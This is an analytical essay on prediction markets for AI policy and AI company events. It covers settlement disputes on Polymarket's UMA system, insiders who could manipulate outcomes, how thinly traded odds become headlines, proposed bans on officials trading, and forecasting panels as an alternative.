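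The main deterrent to corrupt voting is that it would reduce the value of the voters' own tokens. UMA's designers intended corruption to cost more than it could earn. In early 2026, by Shepstone's estimate, half of all UMA tokens were worth about $22 million, while customers had about $330 million on Polymarket. This comparison exaggerates the danger, since no attacker could win all of that money through one contract, and buying half the tokens would push up their price. But the Ukraine vote suggests that an attacker may need only a quarter of the votes cast.

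### Political stakes in settlement

Polymarket has some influence over UMA votes because it can publish clarifications of its own rules. Shepstone cites an analysis that found no case of UMA voters overruling a clarification. A political owner who wanted a particular result would therefore not need to buy tokens to sway the vote, because Polymarket staff could issue a clarification. At Kalshi, the markets team could decide the result itself.

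The clearest example of a politically convenient decision came after American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Polymarket ruled that this was not an "invasion" of Venezuela, so a contract with more than $10.5 million of trading paid out to holders of No. The rules required an operation "intended to establish control" of territory, and a raid to capture one man does not fit that description well. The White House presumably preferred this ruling, and the president's son had joined Polymarket's advisory board the previous August, but no evidence has emerged that the platform's political ties influenced the decision.

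The evidence of conflicts is stronger for token holders, though it concerns money. A Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain data, summarised in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result. DL News saw chat logs in which a token holder said that prominent bettors often asked for votes that matched their bets. Two bettors denied sending such messages. A lawsuit in July 2026 also alleged that the process was open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

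None of this shows that anyone has settled a contract for a political purpose. In the Ukraine case, a Yes settlement happened to imply a diplomatic success for Trump, but anyone holding Yes had a financial reason to want that result.

Officials can influence a vote without holding tokens, because voters treat their words as evidence. In June 2026 UMA holders had to decide whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran was a "permanent" peace deal, a dispute described in Dina (2026), *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. The agreement included a 60-day ceasefire and left sanctions and the nuclear programme for later. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* reports that after the deadline Trump told reporters, "It's a memorandum of understanding," and said that he might resume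 bombing. A president who wanted the market to resolve Yes could have called the agreement permanent, and a similar remark about whether his AI order created a "review" might have decided the June and July contracts.

The risk of a wrong settlement also affects prices beforehand. If the true chance of an event is q and traders expect the wrong result with probability e, a $1 contract is worth q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. With e at 2%, a contract on an event with a 50% chance trades at 50 cents, but one on a bill with a 3% chance of passing trades at about 4.9 cents. Settlement risk therefore makes unlikely bills look more likely to pass than they are.

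### Changing the event to win the bet

A trader with enough power can change an event itself instead of influencing how others describe it. Even a change of date can be enough. If Trump had signed his order on AI models on 21 May, as planned, instead of 2 June, the May contract could have had the opposite result, provided the earlier draft met the contract's rules.

Someone who holds n contracts and can manipulate the outcome to raise the chance of winning by Δ gains nΔ dollars on average. Manipulation is worthwhile for them if nΔ > c, where c is the cost of interfering, including the effort, any harm to their other interests and the risk of punishment.

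Suppose an aide controls the president's diary, and an order has a 60% chance of being ready for signature before a deadline. The aide buys 20,000 No contracts. The purchase pushes up the price, so the aide pays an average of 45 cents each, or $9,000 in total. Without interference, the contracts have an expected payout of $8,000, so the aide expects to lose $1,000. If the aide can guarantee that the signature comes after the deadline, the contracts pay $20,000, for a profit of $11,000. Interference therefore raises the expected payout by $12,000.

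That is not much to risk a job and a possible prison sentence for. The bet is more tempting if the trader is anonymous, the market is deep enough to absorb a larger bet, and a short delay is enough to win. It is also hard to prove that an official delayed something to win a bet, because officials postpone things all the time. When Trump put off the signing, he said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, and the change reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. Sacks and the executives had far more at stake in the order than they could have won in the May contract, which had $169,000 of trading.

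Changing a policy's content is harder. Nobody can pass a bill alone, though a committee chairman can often hold one past a deadline. Companies have more control than officials, since a few people at an AI company can move a release by a day. Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 on 1 July, which decided Polymarket's "by 1 July" contract. That contract had $370,000 of trading by about 20 June. There is no sign that a bet influenced the date, but a one-day delay would have changed the outcome.

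A company can sometimes influence how a market settles just by choosing when to disclose something. Strategy, which holds large amounts of bitcoin, sold some between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. A Polymarket contract on whether it would sell by 31 May settled as No, with 98.6% of the voting power supporting that outcome, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

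The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied this problem inside companies, where the employees who bet on a project may also work on it. Their *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007) works out how much manipulation to expect in equilibrium and how it affects prices. Traders who know that someone can change the result will allow for it, so the price can be a reasonable forecast of a manipulated event and look well calibrated. But the price would then partly reflect other people's bets, which makes it a less direct measure of support for a policy.

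*Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009), by Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo, shows that an organiser can design a forecasting scheme that never rewards anyone for causing harm. In the worst case, with n forecasters, the organiser may have to pay on the order of n times as much as under an ordinary scheme. This is roughly because any forecaster might try to cause harm, so each one needs a personal stake in the good outcome. An exchange cannot give everyone such a stake, because for every Yes contract someone holds a No contract and gains if the event does not happen.

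Contracts on AI bills are fairly safe from this kind of manipulation because their markets are thin and offer little reward for it, although their prices are easy to move. Markets on release dates are deeper, which makes their prices harder to move but increases the reward for this kind of manipulation.

### From a price to a headline

On 10 October 2026 Polymarket's account on X posted "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month", with a link and nothing else. The same day 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) presented the figure to investors. It warned that a pause would hit chip suppliers first, and called 40% too high to ignore because the traders had "real money at risk".

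The post and the article both omit what counted as a pause, how much money traders had staked and the gap between bids and offers. A two-day halt to one training run might have counted, or the question might have required a company-wide stop. If the wording relied on public reports, it could have raised the same problem as Strategy's bitcoin sale, because Anthropic could have paused in October and announced it in November.

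If the gap was wide, the 40% could have been the price of a single small trade. The contract on federal review reached 94 cents after at most about $1,000 of trading, so a striking price on an AI question is weak evidence that many people share that view. The Anthropic contract's result could not by itself show whether 40% was a sensible price.

A platform also chooses which of its thousands of prices to post. Suppose it lists 100 unlikely events at AI companies, each with a true chance of 5%, and stray trades leave five of them priced at 40%. An account that posts only surprising numbers will post those five. All the posted prices will be wrong, although the other 95 are right. Viral odds are therefore likely to be less accurate than the platform's average, even if no one intends this.

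During the 2024 election, outlets including The Wall Street Journal and Fortune reported Polymarket's odds beside polls (Fortune, 2024). Some outlets have now invested in the platforms. CNBC, for example, holds a minority investment in Kalshi as part of a commercial partnership, which it discloses in its coverage.

In June 2026 CNBC reported that Kalshi's traders doubted that the hourly rent on Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip, would end the quarter above a set level. TheStreet, a financial news site, rewrote the story, and the Miami Herald ran it as *Prediction markets are betting against Nvidia's chip prices*. TheStreet's writer mentioned the investment and added that "the megaphone is not neutral". The article gives neither the odds nor the amount traded. Its useful number is the rent, which fell from $6.11 an hour on 30 May to $4.22 on 21 June, according to an index that the startup Ornn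 publishes and anyone can follow without a prediction market.

CNBC's stake in Kalshi gives the network a reason to quote Kalshi's odds often, since publicity brings in customers and makes Kalshi more valuable, though it gives no obvious reason to prefer a high price to a low one. Readers who see the odds in a reprint are less likely to notice the stake.

Fortune (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report alleging that Polymarket paid influencers with American audiences to film fake trades and invent winnings. Staged wins would mostly attract inexperienced customers, but they aren't evidence that the quoted prices were false.

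### Do published odds change what anyone does?

The best evidence concerns voters and comes from election forecasts rather than markets. In experiments for *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that showing people a candidate's probability of winning made them more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. A market price looks the same to a reader as a forecaster's probability, so it probably has similar effects. However, voters do not decide whether an AI bill passes, so the finding is weak evidence about most AI policy contracts.

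Laboratory experiments like those of Oprea, Porter and colleagues show that people use market prices to make forecasts, but it is much less clear that a post about Anthropic would move a share price. Suppose a pause would cut a chipmaker's value by 5%. If the chance of a pause were really 40%, the shares should already have fallen by about 2%, and professional investors would have had good reason to sell. If the shares haven't fallen, an investor has evidence that the people with the most money at stake don't believe the 40% figure.

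The argument that odds sway legislators rests mainly on traders' motives. Rich traders have spent heavily to move prices in election markets, plausibly because they thought people were paying attention to the prices. But this spending doesn't prove that the odds influenced anyone. The reported influences on Trump's AI order were telephone calls from people he knew, who could make their case without a market price.

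A lobbyist might still think it worth trying to move the price of a contract as thinly traded as the one on congressional review of chip exports, where the attempt would cost only a few dollars. The price would then be misleading whether or not any legislator looked at it.

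## Rules and checks that could keep the prices credible

Most of the remedies under discussion in Washington address officials' ability to bet on outcomes they have inside knowledge of or can decide. Fewer deal with thin markets, politically connected owners or badly settled contracts. Some would do little to make the market price on an AI bill more credible, even if Congress adopted them.

### Keeping officials out of the market

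The Senate acted first, voting unanimously on 30 April 2026 to bar senators, officers and staff from prediction markets (Office of Senator Bernie Moreno, *Moreno Resolution Banning Senators from Using Prediction Markets Passes Unanimously*, 2026). Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had proposed a ban on senators alone. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, added staff to the ban and exempted insurance, which also pays out when an event happens (Office of Senator Alex Padilla, *Senate Adopts Padilla Amendment to Resolution Prohibiting Senators from Betting*).

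The Senate rule has an advantage over the criminal law because it would still apply if courts decided that event contracts aren't swaps. DeFi Rate's *Senate Bans Lawmakers from Prediction Markets in Win for Industry* describes the rule as covering any deal whose outcome depends on a specific event. But it binds only the Senate, and DL News' *US Senate bans prediction market trading by Senators, staff* (2026) points out that senators themselves police it.

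The House has done less. In May, Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, proposed a similar rule for members and staff, according to KPBS's *House holds off on prediction market ban despite bipartisan calls for prohibition* (2026). Some members have restricted their own staff instead, according to Roll Call's *Will the House ban staff from prediction markets?* (2026).

In June a House committee approved a narrower bill, the Stop Lawmakers From Predicting Act, by five votes to four. It would ban members, their spouses and their dependent children from betting on policy and election contracts, according to Revell's *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets* (2026). The committee's Democrats tried to add staff and candidates and to ban them from all event contracts, but lost by one vote, according to 杨's *堵住内幕交易*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.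 Leaving out staff is a serious gap for AI policy, because staff draft the bills and often know before most members which clauses will survive.

The Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, which the New York Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced in January, goes further and covers members of Congress and government employees, including those in the executive branch. As introduced, it would stop them from trading contracts on government policy or political outcomes if they had relevant inside information or could reasonably get it through their jobs. In March, Senators Jeff Merkley and Amy Klobuchar proposed a trading ban for senior executive officials.

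These bills appear to have stalled. Schneid (2026), in *Democrats Are Pledging to Crack Down on Trading in Washington*, reported on 2 December that House Democrats were still promising to restrict officials once their party takes control in January. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The executive branch has relied mostly on warnings. The White House sent staff a memo in April advising them against using Kalshi and Polymarket, and the Department of Agriculture reminded its employees of the law against trading on government information. In October the Pentagon forbade its personnel to bet on military operations using non-public information, classified or not, according to CBS News' *Hegseth bans DoD personnel from using nonpublic info to bet*. Such an order doesn't block trades, so an investigator still has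 to show what the bettor knew.

A White House case suggests that existing penalties may be too weak. *Democrats press White House on prediction market betting by staff* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Gabriel Perez, who operated the president's teleprompter, allegedly made more than $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on which words the president would use in over a dozen speeches. He settled with the CFTC, which barred him from trading for three years. *Warren, Merkley Press White House for Answers on Insider Trading Scandal* (Krakoff, 2026) puts the settlement payment at $173,539.

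Suppose that sum includes the profits he gave up, and that those profits were $100,000. Someone in his position would gain $100,000 if he wasn't caught and lose about $73,500 if he was, so the bet would make money on average unless the chance of being caught was above 58%. This calculation leaves out the trading ban, the lost job and the risk of prosecution, which would matter more than the money to most officials.

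Sledge reported on 10 November that Democrats in Congress were calling on the president to bar White House staff from the betting sites. The letter that Elizabeth Warren and Merkley released that day asked instead for a copy of the warning memo and details of staff training and any contacts with the CFTC or the Justice Department about Perez. It set a deadline of 23 November.

Two watchdog groups want a complete ban on trading by officials. CREW's *Executive branch employees must be banned from prediction markets* argues for a ban in the executive branch, and POGO's *Legislation Can Stop Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* would include the president, the courts, and officials' spouses and dependants. A complete ban is much easier to enforce than a rule against trading on secrets, because the trade itself is the offence. Forecasters would lose little information, because officials' secrets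 tend to affect prices only in the last days before an announcement. A ban would also remove the temptation to delay a signature to win a bet.

It would not cover a lobbyist who has seen a draft bill or an engineer who knows a release date, and an official could still pass a tip to a friend. POGO also wants Congress to prohibit contracts on government actions, which would remove contracts on export orders, and probably on AI bills, from licensed exchanges. That would protect the public from insiders in these markets, but it would also end the forecasts the markets provide.

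### Names, position reports and limits

A platform that knows its customers' names can find the official behind a bet, and perhaps also the company moving a price. Kalshi knows its customers' names, while customers of Polymarket's international venue trade from anonymous wallets. In May, James Comer's House Oversight Committee asked both companies how they verify identity (*Comer Launches Investigation Into Insider Trading on Prediction Market Platforms*, 2026).

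Identity checks reveal traders' names only to the platform, so other traders still can't tell whether a large purchase of Yes comes from an analyst or from a chip supplier hedging against a loss.

Brokers and exchanges report large futures positions to the CFTC, which publishes a weekly summary showing how much of each market the four and eight biggest traders hold. The same summary for event contracts would show readers when a price depended on a handful of people. But the CFTC publishes it only for markets where at least 20 traders hold reportable positions. That rule would exclude Polymarket's contract on congressional review of AI-chip exports, which had four traders in total.

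Position limits cap how much one person can bet. Federal law already requires licensed exchanges to adopt limits, or a looser system of monitoring large positions, where needed to prevent manipulation. PredictIt, an older political market, for years limited each trader to $850 per contract.

Such caps make the most sense against someone like the French trader who put $28 million on Donald Trump in 2024. He used four accounts, though, so a cap would have worked only if the platform knew that all four were his. In a thin market a cap does nothing, because moving the price costs less than any sensible limit.

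A dollar cap on each trader's spending can help the manipulator. In the earlier example, moving the price of an unlikely bill from 18% to 40% costs $1,560, and moving it back costs $3,990. Under a $2,000 cap, the manipulator can still make the whole move, but one honest trader can bring the price down only to about 27%, and a second has to bring it back to 18%. A cap on the number of contracts would at least treat both sides alike, since each needs about 5,550.

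### What platforms and AI companies can police

The platforms argue that they already do much of this work. After the Senate vote, Kalshi's chief executive said the company had already barred senators and their staff (Dorson, 2026, *Senate Prohibits Members, Staff From Using Prediction Markets*). The platforms lost little by supporting the ban, since Congress has few members and staff compared with Kalshi's two million monthly users.

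ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes how Kalshi looks for insiders. About a dozen people in its monitoring room search social media and employment records for links between a bettor and an event. For elections, the system compares customers' names with the paid campaign staff listed in federal records. Robert DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement, said this had prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first three months of 2026.

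Name matching works best where a public list exists. There is no public list of the people who know when an AI company will release a model or what an unpublished export rule contains. Such a list would be long, because it would include staff at cloud providers, outside safety testers and journalists who have agreed to hold a story. It would also miss friends who place bets for them.

The number of investigations is also hard to interpret without knowing how many trades were suspicious and what happened in each case. Nobody outside the company can check its claim to have prevented hundreds of cases. It would help if the company published the number of flagged trades, suspensions and referrals to prosecutors for each type of contract. Even then, a platform can only suspend or fine its own customers.

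AI companies can close part of the gap with a staff policy like OpenAI's. A written rule also makes prosecution easier, because it shows that the employee owed the company a duty. A useful policy would name event contracts and cover contractors and suppliers. It could also ban staff from all bets on the company and its competitors, so that the company would not have to prove what an employee knew.

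The company still can't see who owns anonymous wallets. A staff policy also doesn't stop the company itself from hedging, or its executives from buying Yes to make a favourable law look inevitable. Bans on trading on secret information don't cover that, since it is usually public knowledge that the company wants the law.

### Owners, advisers and settlement

Bills about who may trade do not cover the platforms' owners and advisers. In their November letter, Warren and Merkley raised Donald Trump Jr.'s interests in the industry, but federal conflict-of-interest law would not apply to him. It bars executive officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. Trump Jr. is an adult and not an official, and the law exempts the president.

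Congress or the CFTC could instead require exchanges to publish the names, shares and pay of any adviser or large investor closely related to an official who can affect the exchange's licence. Licensed exchanges must already have rules to limit conflicts of interest in their own decisions. A divestment rule would go further by making that person sell their shares, though a sale to a friend or family trust might change little.

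Disclosure would let readers judge the political pressure on the CFTC's supervision. It wouldn't make a thin market deeper, and it might suggest a bias that isn't there, because a stake in Polymarket's licence gives the owner no obvious reason to push an AI contract up or down. A rule that keeps owners and advisers out of decisions on wording, clarifications and settlement would be a more direct protection.

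Even an honest platform can settle a contract incorrectly if its source is compromised. In November 2025, a Polymarket contract with $1.3 million in trading depended on whether Russian forces would take the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. They did not, but just before the contract closed, an employee of the Institute for the Study of War altered the think tank's map to show the town as captured. The employee lost their job, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review.

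Contracts on AI have similar weak points. A contract on which company has the best model may depend on a ranking that a few people maintain, and one on a pause in training may depend on a single news report. Requiring two independent sources and waiting a day before paying out would make tampering harder. For disputes, the platform could appoint outside arbitrators who hold no position in the contract and must publish their reasons.

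Paying an arbitrator to settle disputes could be impractical for small markets. If an arbitrator charged $2,000 per dispute, the fee would be reasonable for the Myrnohrad contract but nearly 50 times the total trading on the chip-export review contract. Wording contracts clearly at the start is cheaper. None of the bills on officials' trading deals with settlement, perhaps because a wrongly settled contract is harder to campaign on than a bet by a White House aide.

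### Would strict rules push trading offshore?

Rules on American exchanges may send traders to venues that don't follow those rules. Americans already account for a large share of the trading on Polymarket's anonymous international venue, despite being barred from it. If Kalshi had to collect more documents, cap positions or drop political contracts, some of its customers could move there. Journalists would then be quoting prices from the venue with weaker checks.

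This objection seems right when applied to a ban on contracts. A ban would remove the regulated price but leave the offshore one, and honest analysts would be more reluctant than insiders to break the law to trade there. Position limits raise the same problem for large traders. Splitting a small market between two venues would also leave less trading on each.

The objection that traders would move offshore is much weaker against a ban on trading by officials, because the ban applies wherever they trade. Both criminal insider-trading cases concern Polymarket's international venue, so insiders were already trading offshore when domestic rules were looser. That venue records every trade on a public blockchain, and prosecutors connected both defendants to their accounts.

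Enforcement would still need the platform's help. The Washington Examiner's *James Comer starts investigation into Kalshi and Polymarket over insider trading* (2026) reports that Comer asked Kalshi about safeguards against customers using offshore sites to avoid US rules. Polymarket can do more about this than Kalshi, because the group of companies that runs its anonymous venue also holds an American licence. The CFTC could make that licence depend on effective location and identity checks at both the anonymous venue and the American one.

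### Forecasts without money

Metaculus and expert panels avoid some of these problems because nobody wins a bet by misleading them. They can also be more accurate. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), the psychologist Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 world events by either trading in a market or stating probabilities directly. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But forecasts from teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for being too close to 50%.

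The teams' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, which is when a company planning for an AI bill most needs a forecast. However, the market in this experiment ranked traders by their earnings and did not pay out their winnings, so it may have attracted less research than a real market with millions of dollars in it. Its traders presumably had no outside stake in the outcomes. A thinly traded contract on a bill also has little money in it, and its traders may have a stake in whether the bill passes.

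In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting and runs expert panels, asked specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments) to estimate the chances of many events. One was an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%, according to the institute's 2025 review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests.

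This record shows that independence from political money doesn't guarantee accuracy, and that a whole panel can be wrong in the same direction. It doesn't show that such panels would do badly on AI bills, because forecasting a vote in Congress is a different skill from forecasting a technology.

Panel members can have outside stakes too. AI researchers may own shares in the companies they forecast, and policy experts may want a bill to look likely. But one person has little effect on a panel's result. If 90 members honestly give a bill chances centred on 18% and ten others say 100%, the average rises about eight points, to 26%, while the median, or middle answer, moves only to the 56th percentile of the honest answers. One person might have moved Polymarket's price on chip-export review by eight points with a few dollars.

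Funders can affect which questions a panel answers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus. It is also a major funder of work on AI safety, including groups that argue for new rules. Readers can check these funding ties, and panels can publish the reasons behind their forecasts.

Panels are also slow. The government's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a monthly survey could have missed the whole dispute. Metaculus can open a question in time, but its community forecast may become outdated if few people return to update it. Markets are better for a widely watched decision due this week, while a panel or a Metaculus question with many active forecasters is usually better for a bill months from a vote.

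### Checking a quoted price on AI policy

A reader can check most quoted prices in a few minutes. Polymarket's contract on congressional review of AI-chip exports, which runs until 31 December 2026, is good practice. Prediction Hunt averaged its price with Kalshi's to get a headline figure of 29%.

The first check is the settlement wording. Polymarket's contract pays only for a law that lets Congress block sales, so the 29% isn't the chance that Congress will restrict chip exports in some way, which may be higher. The law must also be in force by the deadline, which could cause a dispute if the president signed it in late December and its review process started months later.

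The next checks are depth and spread. This contract fails on depth, with four traders and $57 of liquidity before the midterms. The spread is the price of buying Yes plus the price of buying No, minus a dollar. If Yes costs 50 cents and No costs 88 cents, the spread is 38 cents and the midpoint of 31% means almost nothing.

Then the reader can list who gains from the event and who gains from the headline. Chipmakers with Chinese customers would lose revenue if Congress blocked those sales, while makers of rival Chinese chips might gain. 1789 Capital, which has a stake in Polymarket, also owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras. The bill's sponsors would like it to look likely to pass. Polymarket and Prediction Hunt benefit from an interesting price, whether it is high or low. There is no evidence that any of them moved this price, but doing so would have cost little.

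A sudden price jump may mean that someone has inside information, so it is worth checking whether anyone traded. This contract's price rose 24 points between May and July without any trades. A changed quote is therefore at least as good an explanation as the political news for the three-day fall that Prediction Hunt analysed.

The last check is to compare the price with other forecasts. Kalshi's 24% is lower than Polymarket's figure, but Prediction Hunt gives no trading volume for it, so it may be no more reliable. The Metaculus question on chip exports closed in March and covered a decision by the executive branch, not Congress. Without a comparable panel forecast, a reader can start from the low rate at which bills become law, or split the question into steps.

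A version of the bill went into a package of changes to a larger bill in July. Suppose the larger bill has an 85% chance of becoming law by the deadline, the chip provisions have a 40% chance of staying in it, and those provisions have a 60% chance of including the congressional veto. The product is about 20%. If the last figure is only 30%, the product is about 10%. These numbers are guesses, but a reporter can ask a committee's staff about each one, and anyone can read the bill's final text to see whether it includes the veto.
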